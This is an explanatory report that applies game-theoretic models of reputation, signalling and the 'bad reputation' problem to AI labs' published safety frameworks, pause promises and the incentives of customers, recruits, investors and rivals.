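# When a reputation for caution backfires for AI developers

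## What AI labs have promised and how game theory treats reputation

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish promises about safety. A lab typically names a danger, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer systems unaided, and says what it will do if its tests find that danger. A lab that keeps such promises for long enough gains a reputation for caution, meaning that customers, governments and potential employees expect it to be careful even where they cannot check. Economists have modelled reputations like this since the early 1980s with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Their best-known result is that, under the right conditions, concern for its reputation makes even a purely self-interested company keep its promises.

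Under other conditions, the same reputation harms the lab. A rival that knows where a careful lab will stop can plan to overtake it there. Safeguards against criminals also block some paying customers. A lab that has to halt expensive work whenever it finds a danger also has an incentive to avoid finding one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause (to stop training or releasing a model until adequate safeguards are ready).

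### What a safety framework contains

Labs make most of these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks and shows that they have much in common. Most of the labs define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous. Nearly all commit to protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also describe how they will restrict what users can get out of a dangerous model and who oversees the process.

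All twelve labs described safeguards for released models, but only nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve also provided for revising their policies, and Anthropic has done so often. METR's index *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's framework at version 3.4, the fifth version of 2026.

OpenAI's framework has a good example of an if-then promise, triggered when a model reaches a level of ability that OpenAI calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm while it is still developing the model, whether or not it ever plans to release it.

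The trigger became relevant on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, confirmed that the model had reached that level and described delays to parts of its development and release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first statement, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

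It is hard to say how much of the delay the promise caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Astra results and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The precautions did take extra resources, with the new monitoring adding about 20% in computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI itself decided both that the model had met the trigger and that the safeguards were good enough.

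In December 2025, METR counted twelve labs with a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund gave the same total in early 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found frameworks at five of nine leading companies. The other four were DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) had promised a framework when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which grew out of a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed both as signatories without one in late 2025.

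A lab can have a safety framework that is far from thorough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover only the written frameworks, not how faithfully each lab follows its own.

California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, though they still set the thresholds in it themselves. The law's main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

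Labs have also signed several joint pledges with weaker enforcement. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, dates from December. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. When a pledge carries no penalty, signatories keep it mainly because of what others would think and do if they broke it.

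### Who watches a lab, and what they can do

"Other people" covers at least six audiences, and they want different things.

Customers can switch to a competitor. They want a lab careful enough not to cause them trouble, but not so careful that the product stops working. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, and that flagged tasks would stop in software connected directly to the model. The question to test with customers is therefore whether a lab's wish to look careful distorts what it releases and when.

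Recruits can turn down an offer, and staff can resign or talk to the press. Staff also see far more than any outsider. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns, without effect, months before the Hugging Face break-in. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international way to slow development deliberately. If a promise gives a lab reasons not to look for danger, or not to report it, staff are the people most likely to notice.

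Investors decide what capital costs. Duball reports that Anthropic warned them in its IPO prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An investor might value a company more if its caution prevents lawsuits and less if its caution only loses sales, so investors matter most for working out what a reputation for caution is worth.

Those three audiences can all decline to deal with a lab, but rivals and governments can affect it whether or not it deals with them. A rival can match a lab's caution, ignore it or exploit it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that several labs now excuse themselves from strict precautions if competitors don't take them, which makes each lab's conduct depend on guesses about the rest. Governments can buy from a lab, sue it, restrict it or write its promises into law. According to the institute's index, Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon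 contract in 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, and in June of that year the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of another Anthropic model within days of its public release.

Campaigners put pressure on labs mostly through publicity. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, promising shutdown mechanisms, the French group CeSIA replied that the text lacked teeth. Campaigners also grade labs, and their grades reflect their own views as well as the labs' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ in July. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and reports Mistral's objection that the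 method penalises labs that let others download and modify their models. Neither point shows that the grades are wrong, but a lab can lose standing with one audience by doing what another wanted.

### Types, beliefs and patience

In game theory, a player's type is its hidden character. A lab might be careful (it delays a model when tests show danger and otherwise releases it), reckless (it never delays) or alarmist (it always delays). The reckless and alarmist labs are commitment types, meaning that each acts the same way whatever the incentives. A lab's reputation is the probability that observers assign to each type, given what they have seen the lab do.

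Players also differ in how far ahead they look. A long-run player, such as a lab, plays in every period and cares about the future. A short-run player plays only once. A customer who picks the best model this month, without considering how the choice will affect the lab next year, is roughly a short-run player. The discount factor, δ, measures the long-run player's patience. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. The discount factor also accounts for the chance that the game will end, so a lab that expects the AI race to be over in two years will behave like an impatient one, even if its managers are far-sighted.

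An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In equilibrium, observers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They multiply each type's prior probability by the chance that this type would have taken the action they saw, then divide by the sum of these products over all types.

In an example with invented numbers, observers initially think a lab is careful with probability 70%, reckless with 20% and alarmist with 10%. One model in four is dangerous, and only the lab sees the test results. The lab then delays a model. A careful lab would do that a quarter of the time (0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175), a reckless lab never, and an alarmist lab always (0.10 × 1 = 0.10). The total probability of a delay is 0.275, so the probability that the lab is careful falls from 70% to 0.175 / 0.275, or 64%.

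| What observers have seen | Careful | Reckless | Alarmist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| One delay | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Two delays in a row | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| One release without delay | 72% | 28% | 0% |

A single delay shows observers that the lab is not reckless, but it also leaves them thinking the lab is less likely to be careful than they did at the start. After two delays they think it is probably alarmist, even though a careful lab would also have delayed twice if both models were dangerous. This happens because observers can't see the test results. If they could see that the first model was dangerous, careful and alarmist labs would both be certain to delay it, and the probability of "careful" would rise to 88%.

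### The case that reputation helps

The classic result uses a simpler model, in which the lab only chooses whether to take precautions. Suppose precautions cost the lab 1 per period and customers' trust brings in 3. Customers trust the lab only if they think there is at least a 70% chance that it takes precautions. If the two sides interact only once, the lab does better by skipping precautions, whether or not customers trust it. Customers foresee this and stay away, so the lab earns 0. If the lab could commit in advance to taking precautions, it would earn 3 − 1 = 2, which economists call the Stackelberg payoff.

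Now suppose the game repeats and customers assign a 5% chance that the lab is a commitment type, which always takes precautions. An ordinary, self-interested lab can imitate that type. Customers withhold trust only when they put the chance of precautions below 70%. If the lab takes precautions anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability they assign to the commitment type by more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Eight such rounds raise that probability from 5% to above 86%, which is past the 70% threshold, so customers trust the lab from then on.

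So the lab faces at most eight refusals, whatever customers believe about how an ordinary lab behaves. In the worst case all eight come first: the lab loses 1 in each of eight periods and earns 2 in every period afterwards. As a discounted average per period, that is

−1 × (1 − δ⁸) + 2 × δ⁸ = 3δ⁸ − 1.

The lab is guaranteed about 1.77 at δ = 0.99, close to the 2 it would get by binding itself, but only 0.29 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.8 the guaranteed payoff is negative, which makes the guarantee useless because the lab can get 0 by never taking precautions.

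Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) introduced the idea of adding a small probability of a commitment type, using it to explain why an established firm might fight newcomers at a loss to scare off later ones. Fudenberg and Levine (1989, 1992) turned it into a general bound. As Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) recount in *When is Reputation Bad?*, when the players move simultaneously, everyone sees what was done, and observers give some chance to every commitment type, a very patient player earns almost exactly its Stackelberg payoff in any equilibrium. Observers need only think the commitment type possible, and the lab doesn't have to be good as long as it finds imitating that type profitable.

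The result leans heavily on what observers can see. In the example, customers who refuse to deal with the lab still learn whether it took precautions, and that is how it wins them back. Outsiders rarely see that much of an AI lab. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Ely and colleagues show how badly things can go when staying away hides the lab's conduct, and when every action that would attract customers might also look like the work of a bad type. If observers don't give too much weight to types committed to good conduct, a patient player then does no better than if nobody dealt with it at all. (Ely and Välimäki found the first example, a car mechanic whose honest repairs can look like fraud.)

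The eight-refusals argument also assumes that opponents are short-run players, who respond to what they believe about the current period and don't plan for later ones. Many customers fit that description, but rival labs and governments play in every period. They can build reputations for toughness, and they may accept a loss now to change how a lab behaves later. The argument doesn't cover them, because such an opponent might refuse even when it is sure the lab is careful.

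Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a lecture at MIT, contrasts two accounts of reputation. In one, an ordinary player wants observers to take it for a committed one. In the other, a competent player wants to distinguish itself from an inept one. He adds that the contrast breaks down when there are more than two types. Caution poses a further difficulty of its own, because a careful lab has to distinguish itself from two opposite bad types, the reckless and the alarmist. Whatever it does to look less reckless makes it look more alarmist. Its work on its reputation can then leave its customers worse off, which Wolitzky calls "misplaced effort."

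Someone designing or judging a safety promise can first ask how much the reputation is worth to the lab, since a reputation worth little won't restrain it. They can then ask whether the wish to look careful distorts the lab's release decisions, whether people still believe its warnings, and whether the promise discourages it from finding or reporting danger. After that, they can consider how rival labs respond, and then how governments and campaigners do. The answers determine which triggers and exits to write into the promise, and how to make compliance visible and enforceable.

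## Working out what a reputation for caution is worth

A safety promise costs a lab little until a model meets the condition for a pause. The lab then has to pay for the pause or break its promise. If it cares only about money, its choice depends on the one-off cost of the pause (c), what its reputation for caution earns it in each period (v), the chance that outsiders notice a breach (p) and its discount factor (δ). The earnings in v could come from extra sales, easier hiring or cheaper capital.

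### When a promise enforces itself

A lab that keeps its promise pays c now and goes on earning v in every later period. Seen from today, those earnings are worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). A lab that breaks its promise saves c, but with probability p it loses all of those earnings. It therefore keeps the promise if

c ≤ p·δ·v/(1 − δ).

If v = 10, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the future earnings are worth 90. A breach has an even chance of destroying them, so the lab will pay up to 45 to protect them. It will accept a pause that costs 30 but not one that costs 60. At δ = 0.5, the future earnings are worth only 10 and the limit falls to 5, so the lab skips both pauses.

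A lab that expects the AI race to end soon can easily have a discount factor of δ = 0.5. If it discounts money by about 5% a year and thinks there is a 47% chance that the race will end within the year, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.5. A promise the lab made sincerely in calmer times can stop being worth keeping just because the end of the race looks close.

With v still at 10, the most that the lab will pay for a pause is:

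| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 81 | 36 | 9 |

Better detection raises the limit in proportion, but it can't make up for a short horizon. At δ = 0.5, the lab would give up no more than 10 even if outsiders were certain to notice a breach.

The formula assumes that the trigger comes only once and that a lab loses its reputation for good if anyone notices a breach. Both assumptions make the lab more likely to keep its promise. Suppose instead that the trigger comes back with probability q in each later period. A lab that protects its reputation must then expect more costly pauses, which makes the reputation less valuable, and the limit becomes p·δ·v/(1 − δ + p·δ·q). In the example with δ = 0.9, if q is one in four, the limit is about 21, so the lab no longer goes through with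 the pause that costs 30.

Forgiveness also lowers the limit. If customers forget a breach after three periods, the lab risks only three periods' earnings, and its limit falls from 45 to about 12. But the formula leaves out the managers' own concern about the danger. A lab whose managers think a model might kill people will accept a costlier pause than the formula predicts.

Someone judging a promise can also use the formula to find how large v would have to be. If a pause costs 30 and has an even chance of being detected, the reputation must earn at least 6.7 per period at δ = 0.9 and at least 60 at δ = 0.5.

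### Why caution has to cost careless labs more

A reputation for caution is worth nothing unless people believe that the lab differs from its rivals. Under Bayes' rule, an action is no evidence of a difference if careful and reckless labs take it equally often. Signing a pledge with no penalty for breaking it is almost no evidence that a lab is careful.

Costly signalling does change beliefs. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 modelled able workers proving their ability with a degree that less able workers would find too hard to get. Caution can work as such a signal for labs only if a careless lab would lose more by being cautious than it would gain by passing for a careful one, and a careful lab would lose less than that gain.

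Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth 40 to any lab. A careful lab loses 2 for each week of delay, because it uses the time for safety work that it wanted to do anyway, while a careless lab loses 5. The careless lab can copy a delay of up to eight weeks without losing more than it gains, since 8 × 5 = 40. With a nine-week delay, it would lose 45, which is more than the reputation is worth, while the careful lab would lose only 18. Customers can therefore conclude that a lab is careful if it delays for nine weeks, but not if it delays for four, because a careless lab could do the same.

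Expense alone doesn't make a signal credible. If each week cost both labs 2, the careless lab would copy the nine weeks too. Each lab would pay 18 to avoid looking worse than the other, and customers still couldn't tell which one was careful.

Letting in outside inspectors is a promising signal because it is riskiest for the lab with the most to hide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have.

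Moving staff might also be a credible sign of caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is taking more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, off the teams that build its models, after moving dozens of technical staff to security and safety work in recent months. A careless lab would have less reason to do this, because it would lose engineers from model building in exchange for work it doesn't value. But outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for what those people now do.

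### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a careful lab can improve the whole industry by giving its rivals something to copy. In his September essay he describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top, meaning that one lab sets an example and market-like forces then push the others to follow it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes clear that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

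When a lab publishes a new safety technique, its competitors can use it without repeating the research, and when it publishes a detailed analysis of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better.

Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the media. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly implicit.

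This argument is stronger than it might seem. It works as long as rivals want the same researchers, even if they don't care about safety and no government passes a law. Under Amodei's scheme, a company that loses a researcher hears the reason from the person it wanted to hire, whereas it may never find out why it lost a customer.

The argument also answers people who think a careful company shouldn't build frontier models at all. Amodei reasons that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that many companies can build it. A lab that stayed out would have no recruits to send back with a message. He expects a leading lab to do the most to raise other labs' standards, though he thinks a lab that isn't leading can still do so to some extent. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of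 its lead for its mission.

The race to the top and costly signalling are in tension, because a practice works as a signal only if careless labs don't find it worth copying, but spreads only if they do. The same practice can do both in turn, attracting recruits while it is rare and becoming a norm once every lab has it. The first lab then loses its advantage, but it may keep the practice because dropping it would make the lab look worse than its rivals. In the formula, v changes from a benefit for being better than rivals to a penalty for being worse.

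A rival will also copy a practice only if the practice costs less than the recruits are worth. Publishing test results or letting in evaluators plausibly meets that condition, because both are cheap compared with training a model. A pause of several months is much less likely to meet it. So Amodei could be entirely right about X, and the race to the top might still do little to make rivals copy the most expensive promises.

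### What recruits reward

Amodei's account is first-hand, but it relies on the explanations of people who accepted his offer. They were talking to a chief executive known to care about safety, so they had every reason to mention it. The account also leaves open how many companies adopted X after becoming interested in it. A better test would be to measure how often candidates with offers from two labs chose the more careful one, and how much pay they gave up to do so.

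There are other signs that staff care. More than 1,100 people joined the call for a way to slow development, which required little sacrifice, but some have done more. Nolan mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company in recent months. Some argue that Anthropic has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

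These cases are evidence that caution matters to at least some of the people a lab wants to hire. They also suggest that a lab can't count on keeping their goodwill. The people who care most about caution are the most likely to notice when a lab falls short, and they judge it by its own promises, which may go far beyond its competitors'. For recruits, then, v is probably positive and may be large, but it depends on a small group of people who are hard to please.

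### What customers reward

Business customers have selfish reasons to want a careful supplier. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester, which advises companies on technology, includes trust alongside costs among the things that matter to them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes argues that a failure can do more damage as AI agents gain autonomy and access to real systems. Rolfes describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and says a failure could hurt investors partly by damaging business customers' trust.

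These are analysts' judgements, not counts of contracts won and lost. They also concern whether a product is safe for the customer using it. A bank, for example, wants an agent that doesn't leak its data or delete its records. Pausing because a new model could help criminals attack a power station mostly protects people other than the customer. A lab could therefore earn a great deal from a reputation for reliable products but very little from a reputation for caution about catastrophes, which is the one that has to support a promise to pause. The two reputations may be connected if customers who hear that a lab broke a safety promise start to wonder what else it has been careless about.

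The case that buyers choose on capability and price is at least as strong. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was a slowdown for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. He writes that people disliked three successive versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

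The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same quarter. If many customers chose their supplier for its caution, Anthropic should have gained from such a public failure at OpenAI, its main competitor. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic instead struggled relative to OpenAI.

That isn't a clean test of how much customers value caution. Anthropic might have done even worse without the incident, and large companies can take months to change suppliers. Amodei also says in his September essay that Anthropic had had similar though less severe incidents. Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Fable, another Anthropic model, which bear on customers' trust rather than the model's capability. He also notes claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Still, if customers valued caution very highly, Anthropic should have had a better quarter.

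In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, which offers another rough test. Customers did not have to detect the change themselves, yet the company's rapid growth lasted at least until the summer. Either few customers valued the promise or few followed the news about it. But that same month, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models came to a head, so anyone watching saw the company abandon one commitment and suffer serious consequences for keeping another.

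A reputation for firmness can also put customers off. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The warning shows that v can be negative for some buyers, but not that anybody left, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

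Consumers have even less reason than businesses to pay for caution about catastrophes. Suppose a reckless lab raises the risk of a disaster by one in a thousand, and the disaster would cost each person the equivalent of $1 million. Each person's expected loss is then $1,000. But someone who cancels a subscription removes only one customer out of, say, 100 million. If the risk shrinks in line with the lab's sales, canceling reduces that person's expected loss by about a thousandth of a cent. Even a frightened and well-informed consumer might therefore sensibly choose the reckless lab's product if it is better.

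Some people boycott companies out of anger or principle rather than this kind of calculation, and Amodei's remark that customers sometimes respond like recruits may apply to them. But a designer who has no direct evidence about a lab's consumers should set the consumers' part of v close to zero.

### What investors reward

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose. Nolan reports a jump of roughly 7% at the market's opening. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), which does not mention the delay, reports a later rise of 11%, to $102. The shares closed up 15.86%. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) gives a closing price of $106.45 and a gain of $190 billion in the company's market value.

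Investors may have been buying cheaply rather than rewarding caution, because the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. 정 reports this explanation alongside market analysis that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

Anthropic's shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). AI shares in general were also recovering from a sell-off. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.35% on the Monday after a broker's favourable report on its latest model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

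There was also separate news about Anthropic. Nolan describes weekend rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and 정 mentions a Reuters report that it had found weaknesses in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Investors who bought shares because of this news were rewarding capability.

Economists who study how share prices respond to news normally compare the day's movement with a long record of the share's usual movements. Anthropic began trading on November 19, so this was only its seventh day on the market, and its share price had moved by almost 11% on the sixth. The size of the gain is another reason for doubt, because $190 billion is nearly three years' revenue at the third-quarter rate, a lot to attribute to a six-week delay.

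Even without this other news, the rise wouldn't measure v. Investors might have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had a comfortable lead, or that it expected governments to impose similar delays on everyone. More importantly, v is what a lab would lose by breaking a promise, and Anthropic hadn't broken one that day. The change in share price after an unexpected breach would be much more informative.

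Anthropic's flotation prospectus gives a different impression. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that it describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic will lose to its rivals. If management had expected investors to pay extra for caution, it would presumably have advertised that caution more. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the filing of roughly 300, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have legal reasons to disclose risks whether or not investors admire them for it.

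Investors also have limited power over Anthropic for now. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share and puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so a falling share price wouldn't soon force them to change course. It would matter more later, because he estimates the company has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. If a reputation for caution cut the annual cost of raising $100 billion of that by one percentage point, it would be worth $1 billion a year.

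### Why v may fall when a lab needs it most

Buyers can choose mainly on capability and price and still care about caution. When two models are about equally good and cost about the same, trust may well decide who gets the contract, but a clearly better model will usually win anyway. That would fit both the analysts' remarks about trust and Anthropic's disappointing third quarter. It would also mean that v isn't fixed, because a lab would earn a lot from its reputation while it was level with its rivals and much less once it fell behind.

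This makes promises to pause weaker than the simple formula suggests, because a long pause is one way to fall behind. Suppose the earlier lab, with v = 10, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, would fall far enough behind during a pause to cut v to 5. If it keeps its promise, its future earnings from reputation are worth 45. If it breaks the promise, it has an even chance of keeping earnings worth 90, which is also worth 45. The most the lab has a financial reason to pay for the pause therefore drops from 45 to zero. Anyone judging a promise should estimate v as it would be after the pause, with competitors ahead, not as it was when the lab made the promise.

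## Testing whether the wish to look careful distorts release decisions

A lab may make worse decisions to protect a valuable reputation. Suppose its tests show that a new model is safe, but its last few releases have made people nervous. The lab might hold the model back just to look careful. Its users would miss out on a useful product, and users who expected this might never deal with the lab.

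### The mechanic nobody hires

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the best-known model of this problem, shows how a car mechanic's wish to look honest can destroy all the value that honest repairs would have created.

In each period a new motorist arrives with a car that is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. The motorist can't tell which it needs. If the motorist drives away, both sides get 0. Otherwise the mechanic examines the car, finds out what it needs and does one of the two repairs. Each side gets u from the right repair and −w from the wrong one, where w is greater than u.

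An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants. But motorists think there is a small chance that the mechanic is dishonest and replaces every engine. They know which repairs the mechanic did for earlier customers but not what those cars needed, so every engine replacement makes them more suspicious, even when the car needed it.

An honest mechanic who sees many worn-out engines in a row will eventually reach a point where replacing one more would mean losing all future business. It is then in the mechanic's interest to do a tune-up on a car that needs an engine, because a dishonest mechanic would never do that. Motorists realise this, so they avoid any mechanic in that position, even one they think is probably honest. Wolitzky traces the idea back at least to a 1990 model of financial advisers who hide unusual opinions to look clever, and Stephen Morris's 2001 model of advice also relies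 on it.

### The same problem for an AI lab

Ely and Välimäki's model, which is not about AI, can be applied to an AI lab with a few changes. In each period the lab tests a new AI model, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and privately learns which it is. The lab then either releases the model in full or restricts it, for example with heavy filters. A user has to decide whether to come to the lab before knowing what it will do.

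The right decision is to release a safe model or restrict an unsafe one. The lab and the user each gain 1 point from a right decision and lose 2 from a wrong one. Users initially see a 10% chance that the lab is reckless and releases every model. Otherwise the lab is careful, which means it wants to make the right decision but also wants users to come back.

Half the time, a reckless lab gives users a payoff of 1, and the other half it gives them −2, for an average of −0.5. A careful lab that always makes the right call gives them 1. If μ is the probability that the lab is reckless, a user's expected payoff is (1 − μ) − 0.5μ, or 1 − 1.5μ. Users therefore come as long as μ is at most 2/3.

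If a careful lab releases half its models and a reckless lab releases all of them, each release doubles the odds that the lab is reckless.

| Releases in a row | Odds, reckless to careful | Chance that the lab is reckless | Users come if they expect right calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% | Yes |
| 1 | 2:9 | 18% | Yes |
| 2 | 4:9 | 31% | Yes |
| 3 | 8:9 | 47% | Yes |
| 4 | 16:9 | 64% | Yes |
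| 5 | 32:9 | 78% | No |

Suppose a careful lab has released four models in a row and finds that the fifth is safe too. If it releases the model, it earns 1 now and loses all its users. If it restricts the model, it loses 2 now, but it proves that it isn't reckless and can earn 1 in every later period. Restricting the model leaves the lab 3 worse off today but brings in δ/(1 − δ) later, which is more than 3 whenever δ is above 3/4. At δ = 0.9 the later earnings are worth 9, so the lab restricts a model it knows to be safe.

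After four releases, users expect a careful lab to restrict the next model whatever its tests show. Restricting it would be the right decision only half the time, so users would lose 0.5 on average, the same as with a reckless lab. They therefore stay away after the fourth release, however likely they think it is that the lab is careful.

But then the fourth release drives users away, so a careful lab that has made three releases will restrict the next model even if it is safe. Users foresee that as well and leave after the third. The same reasoning applies to the second release and then the first, so no user ever comes. Users were 90% sure that the lab was careful, and if they had been completely sure, each side could have earned 1 in every period.

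The lab can't solve this by restricting safe models only now and then. If careful labs release fewer models, each release becomes stronger evidence that a lab is reckless, and users reach the 2/3 limit sooner.

Wolitzky proves that the mechanic is never hired when δ is above (u + w)/(2u + w), which is 3/4 here. The proof assumes that customers always come once the mechanic has shown he is honest. Without that assumption, customers may come occasionally, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as his patience grows. Patience makes a lab more likely to keep a promise to pause, but here it is harmful, because a patient lab is more willing to make a bad decision today to protect its reputation.

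### Which kind of lab users fear

If users fear an alarmist lab instead, the distortion favors release over restriction. An alarmist lab restricts everything, so each restriction doubles the odds that the lab is alarmist. After restricting four unsafe models in a row, a careful lab will release the fifth even if tests show that the model is unsafe, because only a release can prove that the lab isn't alarmist.

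With the numbers above, this does as much damage as restricting safe models. In reality it could be far worse, since an unsafe release can hurt people who never use the product. A lab known for caution might therefore risk releasing an unsafe model to stop people from thinking it too cautious.

Anthropic faces criticism from two sides. Nolan reports that, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and that the protesters outside its headquarters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also describes researchers who are wary of the company's warnings and critics who think it has overstated what its systems can do. The article mentions that Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos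 model publicly on the grounds that it was too good at finding software flaws. Holding back such a model might reassure the protesters but make the sceptics more suspicious.

In the simple model, a lab that has both released and restricted models can't be reckless or alarmist, so Anthropic could satisfy those who suspect it of either by pointing to its record. Real suspicions are harder to dispel because a reckless lab can restrict a model when it gives up little by doing so. Wolitzky notes that his result also holds if the dishonest mechanic merely prefers replacing engines and chooses when to do so.

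*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* suggests that paying customers push inspectors toward leniency. It examines California's vehicle emission inspections, in which garages decide whether cars are clean enough to drive. Customers want their cars to pass, although other people breathe most of the exhaust. Customers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and garages' failure rates also affected demand more widely.

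AI customers are in a similar position when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt others. A lab may release too much to win their business, or restrict too much to please campaigners and safety-minded recruits. Which way its decisions are distorted depends on whom it most needs to please, so it is worth finding that out before assuming that a reputation for caution leads to too much caution.

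### Checking whether the conditions hold

Ely and colleagues worked out what makes a situation like the mechanic's go wrong. Their result, put in terms of a lab and its users, requires all of the following:

1. Users can leave, and once they have left, later users learn nothing more about how the lab behaves.
2. Everything the lab could do to attract users has some chance of looking like the work of a bad type.
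3. The lab has an alternative that makes it look better but serves users worse.
4. Users don't think it too likely that the lab is committed to good conduct.
5. Users can do nothing worse to the lab than leave.

If users could see the lab's test results as well as its decisions, the second condition would fail. Careful and reckless labs both release safe models, so releasing a model that had visibly passed its tests would leave the odds at 1:9. Ely and colleagues prove that no game in which everyone observes the long-run player's conduct can meet all their conditions. They also show that a patient player in such a game can typically do about as well as if nobody had suspected it of being a bad type.

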